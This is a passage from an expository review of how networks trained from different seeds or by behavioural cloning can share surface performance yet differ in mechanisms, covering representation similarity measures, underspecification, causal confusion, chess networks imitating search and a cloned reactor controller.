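A common method is singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). The first step discards directions in which a network's activity hardly varies, typically keeping enough to account for about 95% of the variation. The second finds a weighted sum of one network's remaining activity and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. This is repeated for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average correlation. Rotating a network's activity doesn't change the score. If the first step discards nothing, stretching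 the activity doesn't change it either, though stretching does change the angles that relative representations use. In that case, the two carts that stored distances as "newer and older" or "newer and change" would get a perfect score of 1.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied SVCCA to recurrent networks, whose hidden activity carries over from one step to the next. The study covered every combination of four network designs, two activation functions (the nonlinear step in each unit), three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. With 30 seeds for each of the 96 combinations, there were 2,880 networks per task. In one task, three input channels occasionally delivered a +1 or a −1, and the network had to keep outputting the latest value from each channel.

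The networks learned this task well, but their geometry differed. Their SVCCA scores clustered by design and activation function, so much of the variation came from choices that an experiment that varied only the seed would hold constant.

A high SVCCA score does not show that two networks solve a task in the same way, or even that both can solve it. In a task where the network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, the average correlation between a trained and an untrained network could be higher than between two trained networks with different activation functions.

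### Following the dynamics

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also compared the networks' fixed points. A fixed point is a pattern of activity that doesn't change from one step to the next while the input is constant. In the three-channel task, the network has to remember one of 2³ = 8 combinations of values. A typical network had a stable fixed point for each combination, and these lay roughly at the corners of a cube. It also had unstable fixed points between the corners, where a small push sends the activity towards one corner or another.

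To compare these structures, the researchers started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where its activity went. They turned the results into a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links. The graphs were very similar across all the designs and activation functions, even though the geometry was not. Comparing geometry can therefore make two networks look different when both store the same eight memories in much the same way.

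The shared structure has some exceptions. The method can compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers excluded the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number. Any network with a different mechanism was more likely to be among those excluded. In the task with two noisy signals, the structure of the fixed points also varied with the activation function.

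Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found larger differences between networks of a single design. Their simplest example has two units and four weights. The network's activity starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) at time 10. Among 10,000 networks trained from random starting weights, some moved to a fixed point near the target and stayed there, some went round a loop that passed near the target, and some passed through the target and faded to zero. Some of these solutions formed a continuous family, in which the weights can change gradually while the network still does the task. Others were isolated, so any path to them led through weights that failed the task.

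Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three harder tasks. In one task, the network received a "ready" pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a "set" pulse. It then had to wait the same interval again before producing a "go" pulse. One network used a single path of activity for both waits. The ready pulse started its activity at the beginning of the path, and the set pulse moved it to a point where the remaining distance to "go" matched the interval. Another network used separate regions of activity for the two waits, and its activity moved roughly in a circle during the first.

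Both networks were accurate on the intervals they had trained on. But when the set pulse was very late, the first network's activity reached the end of its path and the network produced "go" before the pulse arrived, while the second network's activity kept circling. The networks therefore differ in their algorithm and not just their coordinates, because no relabelling of the activity would turn a path that ends into a loop.

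The researchers summarised each network as another kind of graph, in which a node stood for a region of activity with the same output and the same possible past and future, and a link stood for the passage of time or the arrival of a pulse. Four graphs described 93% of the 400 networks. Activity recorded during ordinary trials partly indicated a network's type, but it could not distinguish the two most common types, which differed only in what they did after the "go" pulse.

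### Why some tasks have one common solution

Turner and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of the 2019 study because the earlier tasks required an informative output at every step, whereas theirs required one only at the end of a trial. When they tried the task with two noisy signals, their networks differed in degree but not in kind. If the tasks do explain the difference between the studies, a cloned policy that has to steer continuously may have fewer possible mechanisms than one that waits a long time before a single action. None of these studies tested this on clones.

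A task may allow other solutions even when networks from every seed find the same one. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks on the two-signal task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. All 40 stored the running total as a position along a line of approximate fixed points, with one line for each signal.

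Another network was trained on the same task, with a penalty if its activity could linearly predict the original network's activity. It also learned the task, but its activity oscillated instead of moving along a line of fixed points. A similar penalty led to networks that solved the three-channel memory task without using stable fixed points to store the values, and ordinary training had never produced either kind of solution.

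### What makes networks more alike

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how several training choices affect this variation. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering values on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, and tracking position from speed and direction. Each group contained 50 networks with different initial weights, and they stopped training each network soon after it reached a set error level.

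They measured variation in three ways.

- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial, or of the delay in the pulse task, and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors. This measures differences outside the training conditions, because within them the networks perform almost equally well.
- For dynamics, they used dynamical similarity analysis, which fits a linear rule that predicts each network's next activity from its recent activity. It then compares the rules of two networks after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. Two networks can therefore differ on this measure even if they pass through similar patterns, provided they move between them differently.
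- For weights, they calculated the distance between two networks' recurrent connections after finding the best reordering of the hidden units.

The weight measure removes only one of the symmetries that make equivalent networks look different. These networks used the tanh function, for which tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its connections to and from other parts of the network therefore leaves the output unchanged, but can increase the measured distance.

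The table shows how variation changed as each factor increased.

| Factor | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | less varied | more varied | less varied |
| Feature learning | less varied | more varied | more varied |
| Network size | less varied | less varied | less varied |
| Penalties favouring sparse or low-rank connections | less varied | less varied | less varied |

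The researchers made tasks more complex by adding channels, lengthening the delay between the pulses or requiring an extra output. For example, a network that had to report which pulse was larger might also have to report by how much. Fewer kinds of dynamics can meet the stricter requirements, so the networks' dynamics became more alike. Their weights, however, became less alike, perhaps because harder tasks require larger changes from the random starting values.

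Feature learning is how much training changes the hidden units' responses. A network with little feature learning mostly combines its initial random responses, which differ between seeds. Widening a network usually reduces feature learning, which can make the dynamics more varied and hide the effect of size. Huang and colleagues used a scaling method that let them adjust feature learning separately from network size. A sparsity penalty pushes many connections to zero, and a low-rank penalty reduces the number of independent patterns in the connections. Both remove activity that the task does not need.

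The effect of feature learning is the most relevant to trust. As feature learning increased, the networks' dynamics on ordinary trials became more alike, but their errors on longer trials became more varied. The researchers suspect that the networks fitted the training conditions too closely. A developer could find that several networks have very similar dynamics during normal operation and still see them fail differently when a trial lasts longer. The result also depends on the measure, since SVCCA did not show the same pattern as dynamical similarity analysis.

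In a later summary, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) recommends larger networks, structural penalties or harder tasks for researchers who want to find a common mechanism, and smaller networks or less feature learning for those studying individual differences. Like the networks in the 2019 and 2021 studies, the networks behind this advice learned specified target outputs rather than an expert controller's actions. Their outputs also did not affect their later inputs, so these experiments could not show how small differences between clones build up in use.

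### Explanations of driving decisions

*Rashomon in the Streets* measured variation in explanations of real driving. It used 2,131 short scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving videos. Each scene was a graph whose links described the relations between pairs of road users over five frames, such as "close" or "far". The models had to predict which of 12 combinations of direction and speed matched the recording car's action, and the researchers then looked for the object that had caused the action.

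The researchers trained 100 gradient-boosted models, each combining many decision trees, which processed the car and one other object at a time. All 100 performed within 2% of one another, so all qualified for the Rashomon set. They also trained 116 graph neural networks, which processed the whole scene at once. Of these, 32 reached at least 95% of the best network's performance. The researchers then used SHAP to rank the features behind each explanation and measured how well the models agreed.

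One of their two measures, Kendall's W, compares complete rankings. If m models each rank n features, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's total rank and the average total, then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 1/m when they are unrelated. For the three taxi policies whose full rankings appear earlier, S is 690.5 and W is about 0.93, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings.

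The other measure, Fleiss' kappa, is based on how often models agree, beyond what chance would produce, on whether each feature is important. A feature counts as important if it is among a model's top k. *Rashomon in the Streets* bases chance on a uniform distribution, which would mean 0.5 with two labels. That makes kappa hard to interpret when k is small. If two models each select one feature out of 40, and they select different ones, they still agree that the other 38 are unimportant. That is 95% of the labels, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.9. This problem does not arise when k is 20, half of the features.

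*Rashomon in the Streets* found significant disagreement between the explanations, and concluded that this ambiguity is a property of the problem and not just of one type of model. The disagreement appeared in both tree models and neural networks, which supports that conclusion, but two model types and one dataset are not much to generalise from. The paper also describes a stricter experiment from 2023, in which Müller and colleagues trained models from different starting weights to give exactly the same outputs on a dataset. The explanations of these models still disagreed considerably.

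### Similar rules, different actions

Conversely, two policies may look alike in a summary of what they have learned but act differently. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) used reinforcement learning rather than cloning to train eight policies, each with a different seed, to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right.

To describe the policies, Liu divided each of the four measurements of the cart and pole into four ranges, which made 256 possible conditions. A program then extracted rules from each policy's training record. It wrote a rule, such as "under condition 37, push left", when the policy had taken the same action at least eight times under a condition and at least 70% of the time that condition arose.

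Two of the policies had a rule overlap of 0.58, meaning that 58% of the different rules across their two sets appeared in both. They had rules for 77 of the same conditions, and the rules gave the same action every time. Liu then compared the two policies' actions in 10,000 new states, 5,000 from each policy's own runs, and found that they agreed in only 51.38%. Tossing a coin would give 50%, and always guessing the more common action in each policy's runs would give 51.32%.

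One of the two policies kept the pole up for the maximum 500 steps, while the other averaged about 131, so they are not an example of different mechanisms producing equal performance. Someone who saw only their rules would have had little reason to expect this gap in performance.

Liu suggests that the conditions may have been too broad. Two policies can share a rule for a condition and still disagree in many of the exact states it covers. The source of the rules could also have contributed to the disagreement, because they came from the whole of training, when the policies were still changing and sampled their actions at random, whereas the comparison used each finished policy's most probable action. In the states that the weaker policy visited, the stronger one pushed left 4,994 times out of 5,000, while the weaker one pushed left and right almost equally often.

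## When do hidden differences change what a controller does?

A hidden difference between two clones changes what they do only if one of them reaches a state in which they would act differently. This can happen when two cues that always agreed in the recordings disagree, as when the cart's guide line bends away from the wall, or when the task goes on for longer, as it did for the taxi clones after five jobs. A disturbance or the clone's own accumulated errors can also take it into a state the expert never visited. The seed may then determine what the clone does, but sometimes every clone trained on the same data makes the same mistake.

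### Equal on the usual test, unequal elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test, which uses held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may still behave very differently on data from other sources.

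One example from D'Amour and colleagues has only two unknowns. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person at first infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of cases grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this rate but not β or D separately. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early cases by gradient descent, the forecast depended on their starting value of D.

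They found the same thing in large neural networks when they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs had no clear relation to its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

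An unfamiliar input can also lower every copy's accuracy by about the same amount. When the photographs were much too bright, accuracy fell to 60.7%, but the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.3 points.

D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a model has to rely on a misleading cue to do as well as possible on the training data. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a model trained with a different seed would probably have relied on them too. Comparing models trained with different seeds can reveal underspecification, but it can't reveal a fault that all the models share.

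### The brake light

Clones are prone to this kind of shared fault. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate it in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver brakes for a while, so the camera records many frames in which the light is on and the correct action is to brake.

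Suppose the camera takes ten frames per second and the driver brakes for three seconds. A clone that brakes exactly when the light is on gets the first of these 30 frames wrong, because the light has not come on yet, and brakes for one frame too long at the end. In a minute of driving with one such stop, it is wrong in 2 of 600 frames. It would do about as well on held-out recordings, where the light follows the brake in the same way.

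On the road, the clone doesn't brake because it relies on a dashboard light that comes on only when it is already braking. A second clone, trained with the dashboard masked, can't use the light. In the example, it responds to the pedestrian instead and drives well, although it has less information than the first.

The light and the next action are correlated because both depend on what the driver was doing a moment earlier. P(brake | light on) is close to 1 in the recordings, but the recordings don't show how likely braking would be if someone switched the light on by hand. Statisticians write that probability as P(brake | do(light on)), and here it would be no higher than the overall probability of braking.

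De Haan and colleagues tested how much harm a cue like this can do by cloning experts on five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. For each task, one group of clones also saw the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. The other group saw random noise instead, except in the games, where it saw the original picture. The two groups had the same network design and demonstrations, and both reached almost zero error on held-out data.

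As the number of demonstrations grew, the clones without the extra input approached the expert's performance. Those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clones with the extra input had a lower held-out loss than those without it but scored worse when they played. The lower loss shows that the extra input improved predictions of the expert's actions, so the random seed was not simply choosing between solutions that predicted those actions equally well.

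As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose first training one network to act on any subset of its inputs. In each training example, a random mask G multiplies each input by 1 or 0, and the network receives both the masked inputs and G. The researchers then run the network with different masks and record the total reward for each run. From these results they estimate a weight for each input and keep the inputs that help. They describe a Pong screen with 30 numbers, so there are about a billion possible masks but only 30 weights to estimate.

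On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this method identified the correct inputs and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. A second version asks the expert what to do in the states where the masked policies disagree most. This version needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which took tens of thousands to reach a similar level on the hopping task, but didn't work on the Atari games.

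Both versions depend on information that is not in the recordings, either rewards or new answers from the expert. They also work best when each input is either a cause of the expert's action or irrelevant to it. When the researchers mixed the hill-climbing inputs together, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 for the version that uses rewards and from −140 to −165 for the version that asks the expert.

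### Repeating the previous action

The researchers in that experiment added the misleading input on purpose, but a controller that sees several recent frames can often infer the previous action from them. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the result the copycat problem. If a driver waits at a red light for 50 frames and then drives for 50, the rule "repeat the previous action" is correct in 98 of the 99 frames that have a previous action. It fails only when the driver sets off, so a clone that follows it will wait forever.

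Wen and colleagues looked for this habit in clones trained to control six simulated robots. Each clone saw the two latest observations. For every clone and expert, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. The clones were more predictable than their experts on all six robots. For the hopping robot, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. Clones that were much more predictable than their experts tended to perform worse, and some clones never got a running robot to move.

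Consecutive actions are usually similar, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the clone needs to choose the next one. Wen and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the previous action from the clone's representation and the correct next action, while training the clone to make this prediction difficult. Because the second network already receives the next action, the clone can keep what the two actions have in common. This improved performance considerably and required only recordings, but the designer has to know in advance which cue to suppress.

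In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) try another way to find the misleading cue. They vary the state in which a run begins and use the results to decide which inputs to mask. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this method never masks an input that influences the expert, and they test it on two simple control tasks.

The problem persists in much larger policies. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It notes that each case has so far needed either its own fix or DAgger, which is general but resource-intensive. It also cites earlier researchers who reject the causal explanation and attribute the problem to feedback, in which a clone's actions change its later inputs. Both explanations apply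 to the brake-light example, where the clone relies on the wrong cue, the brake light, and keeps that light off by failing to brake.

### Drivers that crash and drivers that stop

Causal confusion can make all the clones trained on a dataset fail in the same way. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) gave early evidence that cloned drivers can also fail differently because of the random seed. The expert was a program that drove in the CARLA simulator and knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. The clones received only a camera image, their own speed and a route instruction such as "take the next right".

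Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks on the same ten hours of driving, with different seeds. They tested both in dense traffic, in a town and weather conditions that were not in the training data. The first network tended to press the throttle harder, and many more of its runs ended in collisions, often with the car in front. The second completed more runs but also ran out of time more often, because it kept stopping when there was no danger.

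They then trained the same design 12 times, and the success rate varied between runs by up to 42% in dense traffic and 23% on empty streets. Starting every run from weights pretrained on photographs reduced the variation to 4% on empty streets, but only to 38% in dense traffic.

The researchers also describe what they call the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, so a clone can learn that low speed means no throttle. Runs in which the car stayed still became more common as the training set grew. Also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

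### Four seeds and an arm that did not start

More recently, Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained several kinds of policy to control a physical robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. The task was to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds and ignore two red ones. The policies included SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model with robot pretraining, and ACT, which has no robot pretraining and predicts 100 actions at a time. Cowling trained each with four seeds on the same 200 demonstrations, then tested every policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls.

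The results for SmolVLA were:

| SmolVLA policy | Trials in which the arm started | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Second | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Third | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Fourth | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The differences in success could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The differences in starting are much harder to explain that way (p = 0.001), and they arose even though all four policies began from the same pretrained weights. Once the arm had started, the policies did not differ detectably.

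These samples are small. When Cowling tested the same policy twice, the number of successes differed by an average of two out of ten. The p-values are not corrected for the study's many comparisons. No SmolVLA seed was consistently better than the others across training sets of different sizes.

With 200 demonstrations, ACT's four policies together succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. But with only ten trials per policy, the test could have detected only large differences, so it doesn't show that ACT policies trained from different seeds are equivalent.

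*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compares the arm's results with the policies' errors on 25 held-out demonstrations, measured as the average difference between the policy's actions and the operator's. The error measurements are new, but the robot results come from 930 of the original 1,340 trials, so they are not a second test of the seeds on the robot. The error differed by only about 1% among SmolVLA seeds trained on the same demonstrations and by 4% to 7% among ACT seeds, although ACT's results on the robot were more consistent.

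SmolVLA's main failure, never starting to move, did not show up in tests on held-out demonstrations because the operator always moved eventually. A typical demonstration begins with 2.8 seconds of waiting, when the correct action is to stay still, so a policy that never starts gets those frames right. In the later frames the arm is already moving, which never happens when the stuck policy controls the robot.

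A retraining experiment supports this explanation. Diffusion Policy, another kind of policy in the study, failed to start in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the waiting from the start of the demonstrations and retrained it, it failed to start in 15 of 150. The same explanation is plausible for SmolVLA, but Cowling did not retrain that policy on the cut demonstrations. The explanation also can't be complete, since ACT learned from the uncut demonstrations and always started.

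### What averages can hide

An experiment with a simulated violin seems at first to suggest that seeds matter little. In *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model*, Beigi and Conneely (2026) trained small networks to control the force and speed of a bow. The expert was a rule that consulted a table of the forces and speeds at which the string produces a normal tone. The score was the percentage of control steps in which the string produced that tone.

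On the A string, one network scored 94.8% when it started with a suitable force and speed, but 40.9% when it started with the highest force and speed allowed. Beigi and Conneely also trained 20 networks of the same design, with a slightly different procedure and a different seed each time. The networks' average scores over four test conditions had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. By these figures, the starting condition matters much more than the seed.

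However, 4.4 points was the lowest of 24 such standard deviations, one for each combination of six network designs and four strings, and the highest was 24.3. The comparison is also uneven, because it measures one network's results in separate conditions against averages over all the conditions.

Suppose a network does well in three conditions but loses 60 points in the fourth. Its average falls by only 15 points. If another network loses 60 points in a different condition, the two have the same average, and the standard deviation of the averages is zero, even though the networks fail in different circumstances.

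Something similar happened with one of the recurrent designs on the E string. Its 20 networks scored an average of 56.9% over the four conditions, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. In one condition, the experimenters forced the bow almost to a stop for three control steps in the middle of the stroke. Eight networks never recovered, and kept the string vibrating normally in less than 9% of the remaining steps. All 20 networks averaged 24.6% in this condition, but you can't tell from that average alone that some of them never recovered.

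Even on a single test, models with similar accuracy can disagree about many of the individual cases. D'Amour and colleagues tested their 50 image classifiers on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The classifiers' accuracies were almost equal, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but on average two classifiers gave different labels to 51% of the photographs.

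### From different behaviour to different mechanisms

When two seeds behave differently, a guess about what each has learned can be wrong, as an experiment in reinforcement learning shows. The experiment is only an analogy for cloning, because its agents learned from rewards rather than by copying an expert. Researchers trained more than 1,000 agents in simple mazes, many of them to reach a yellow line, and then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Two agents that differed only in their seed both navigated well, but one went to a green line and the other to the yellow gem.

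The agents' choices depended on the colour of the line. When it was red instead of green, most agents went to the gem, and when it was blue, all of them did. An agent that looked only for the shape would have gone to the line every time, so the difference between the first agent and the second was not simply that one had learned to look for a shape and the other for a colour. The agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so either of those channels was enough to find the yellow line during training. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to detect their goal through a particular channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. This explanation did not account for every agent's choices.

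Likewise, if two deterministic clones choose different actions in the same state, their mechanisms must differ somewhere, as the taxi clones' did, but perhaps only in degree. Cowling suggests that the seed mainly affected how strongly each SmolVLA policy learned the waiting at the start of the demonstrations. All four policies might use the same cues in the same way, with slightly different weights. In physical trials, the same policy can succeed once and fail the next time, so a difference in results is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than a difference in actions is.

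To find out what differs, researchers have to change part of the controller or its inputs and observe the effect, which can be hard to interpret. The rule that the violin controllers imitated used only the position of the bow and the previous commands, but the networks also received four measurements of the string's vibration. Beigi and Conneely held these four inputs constant in one trained network and repeated the test in which the bow almost stops. The score fell from 79.7% to 23.7% on the E string but rose from 71.2% to 88.0% on the G string. The network was clearly using inputs that the rule did not use. But holding them constant also produced combinations of inputs that did not occur in training, which could have caused some of the change.

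Beigi and Conneely suspected that the eight recurrent networks became stuck because the sudden stop had left their memory in a state they could not recover from. In this design, the current input alone determines how much of its memory a network keeps. When they cleared the memory at every control step, all eight networks recovered, with scores between 54.8% and 75.9%. Clearing it also raised the scores of 11 of the other 12 networks, so the seeds may all have had the fault and differed only in how badly it affected them.

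## Does a cloned policy reach its actions the way the expert did?

When the expert is a program that searches or optimises, a cloned policy usually doesn't reach its actions the same way. Storm, the expert for the taxi clones, found its actions by solving the whole MDP, while each clone chose its actions with a single pass through a network. An exact clone has to store whatever the expert's later actions depend on, but it can compute those actions differently. The difference matters most when the expert's calculation also made the expert reliable.

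### Chess without search

The chess engine Stockfish chooses a move by searching through possible moves and replies, scoring the positions it reaches, and working back to the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could reproduce the results of this search without searching itself. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced scores for about 15.3 billion moves across about 530 million positions. Scoring them one at a time would take about 24 years.

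The network that made the paper well known is not a behavioural clone. It has 270 million parameters and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate. Another variant estimates the value of positions instead of moves. Only the remaining variant is a clone, which receives a position and predicts Stockfish's choice. Ruoss and colleagues compared the three using smaller networks of 9 million parameters:

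| The network predicts | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's move chosen | Rating lead over the clone, same games | Rating lead over the clone, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | 492 | 252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's move (clone) | 65.7% | 56.7% | – | – |

The same games provide about 30 times as many examples of moves as of positions, which explains much of the first network's advantage over the clone. But even with equal numbers of examples, the clone trailed by about 250 rating points, a gap at which the stronger player's expected score is about 81%. Ruoss and colleagues think this is because the clone's data includes only which move was best, not how good that move and the alternatives were.

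The large move-value network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2299 against other programs. It also scored 2299 in a tournament between programs, where the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data scored 2711. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because the rating depends so much on the opponents and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

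Stockfish also supplied some of the moves in the games on Lichess. The researchers had recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network's ratings did not distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them. To prevent this, the program played Stockfish's top move whenever both the network and Stockfish rated the network's top five moves above 99%.

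Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a true clone with 270 million parameters on almost the same positions. On test positions, it chose a newer Stockfish's top move 56.3% of the time and one of its top three moves 79.5% of the time. The clone therefore differs from the expert in its actions as well as in how it chooses them, although some mismatches must be between moves that are about equally good.

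The clone then played a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, whereas the clone had learned only from standard games. Yet its rating on Lichess was about the same in both forms, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings.

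### Look-ahead in a single pass

A 16-layer network cannot repeat Stockfish's long search in one pass through its layers, but it could still look a few moves ahead. The best evidence that a chess network can do this comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with a search. Its policy network learned to predict how often the engine's own search visited each move, so it imitates Leela's search rather than Stockfish's. The visit counts it trained on also contain more information than a single best move.

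In 2024 Jenner and colleagues examined a 15-layer Leela network by activation patching. They ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, perhaps with one piece removed, that strongly changed the network's output. They then repeated the original run but replaced one square's activity with its activity from the altered run. If this made the correct move less likely, the network had been using information stored at that square. One of the most important squares was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply.

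Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found the same look-ahead in puzzles that the network got wrong. They calculated the move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but a later layer replaced it, usually with a quieter one. Even in these puzzles, a simple classifier identified the player's following move from the hidden activity with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. In one example, they set to zero a single number that carried information from the destination of the following move to the destination of the first, and the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

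When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the unsolved puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average, so the expert would have solved them. The network had part of the solution, but its last layers overrode it. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play, so they shifted the activity in a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of a separate set of such puzzles.

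These interventions show that future moves influence the choice, but not that the network compares many lines of play as a search does. They also cover only one Leela network, so it is still unknown whether clones of Stockfish look ahead.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the activity of another Leela network into features, many of which correspond to recognisable chess concepts. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. In one position, the network gave a checkmating queen move a probability of 28.8%, which fell to 9.3% when the researchers copied the rook feature onto the queen's target square, as if a rook defended it. They also compared the features that most influenced the network's two top-ranked moves across many positions. Only about 7% of the features important to either move were important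 to both. This suggests that the network evaluates moves in parallel and largely separately, whereas a search program explores them mostly in turn.

Training a network to copy a search can also teach it moves that are wrong for playing without search. A move that wins only if the player finds several exact follow-ups suits a program that will search again on its next turn, but it may be a poor choice for a network that won't. Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further by letting it play itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and it played at least as well as before.

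### A reactor controller without its optimiser

In chess, a clone that plays without search loses some games. A nuclear reactor's controller has to stay within a safety limit, and in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) measured how often clones stayed within it in simulation. The controller helps the reactor follow changes in electricity demand by adding boron to the cooling water or diluting the boron already there. Boron slows the reaction by absorbing neutrons. The controller must also keep the balance of power between the upper and lower halves of the core within five percentage points of a target.

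The expert is an optimiser that uses model predictive control. From the current state and expected demand, it predicts how the reactor would behave over the next 30 minutes under different settings. It searches for three settings, each lasting ten minutes, that keep the balance as close as possible to the target without breaking the limit. As time passes, it repeats the calculation from the new state.

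The researchers recorded the optimiser's choices in 260 simulated runs of 48 hours each and trained networks to predict all three settings directly. They then used DAgger to add 100 runs for each network. On 1,000 new runs, the optimiser took an average of 348 seconds per run, while the clones took about 20 seconds, nearly all of it for simulating the reactor.

The clones' settings differed from the optimiser's by less than 1% on average, but between 2.2% and 7.8% of their runs broke the safety limit, depending on the design. The optimiser never broke it. The design that matched the optimiser best broke the limit in 4.7% of runs, while a slightly less accurate one did so in 2.2%. In one failed run, the demand for power was rising and then suddenly fell, and the clone let the balance drift past the limit.

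The optimiser predicts the consequences of its settings and searches for ones within the limit. The clone has learned only which settings the optimiser chose, and its training objective does not include the limit. Beja-Battais and colleagues found that the boron concentration and the reactor's fast-changing variables had the most influence on the clone's output, which fits the physics. This shows which inputs the clone uses, but not whether it predicts the effects of its actions.

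They recommend using the clone to give the optimiser a first guess, then letting the optimiser search from there and make the final choice. This saves only about 15% of the computing time, but three of the four designs then stayed within the limit in every run, and the fourth did in 99.6% of runs. Staying within the limit still isn't guaranteed, because the optimiser stops after at most 30 rounds of improvement and relies on its model of the reactor being correct.

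### Training on the expert's steps

If the expert is a program, developers can record its intermediate steps as well as its actions. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, trained networks to reproduce such steps in order before choosing an action. In one task, the expert solved a maze by breadth-first search. It marked the squares one step away, then those two steps away, and so on until it reached the goal. It then traced the route back to find the best first move.

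The researchers saved a map of the marked squares after every round of the search. The network learned to draw each map from the one before and to read the action off the last map. If s is the maze, x₀ to x_L are the maps and a is the action, the network's probability for the whole sequence is

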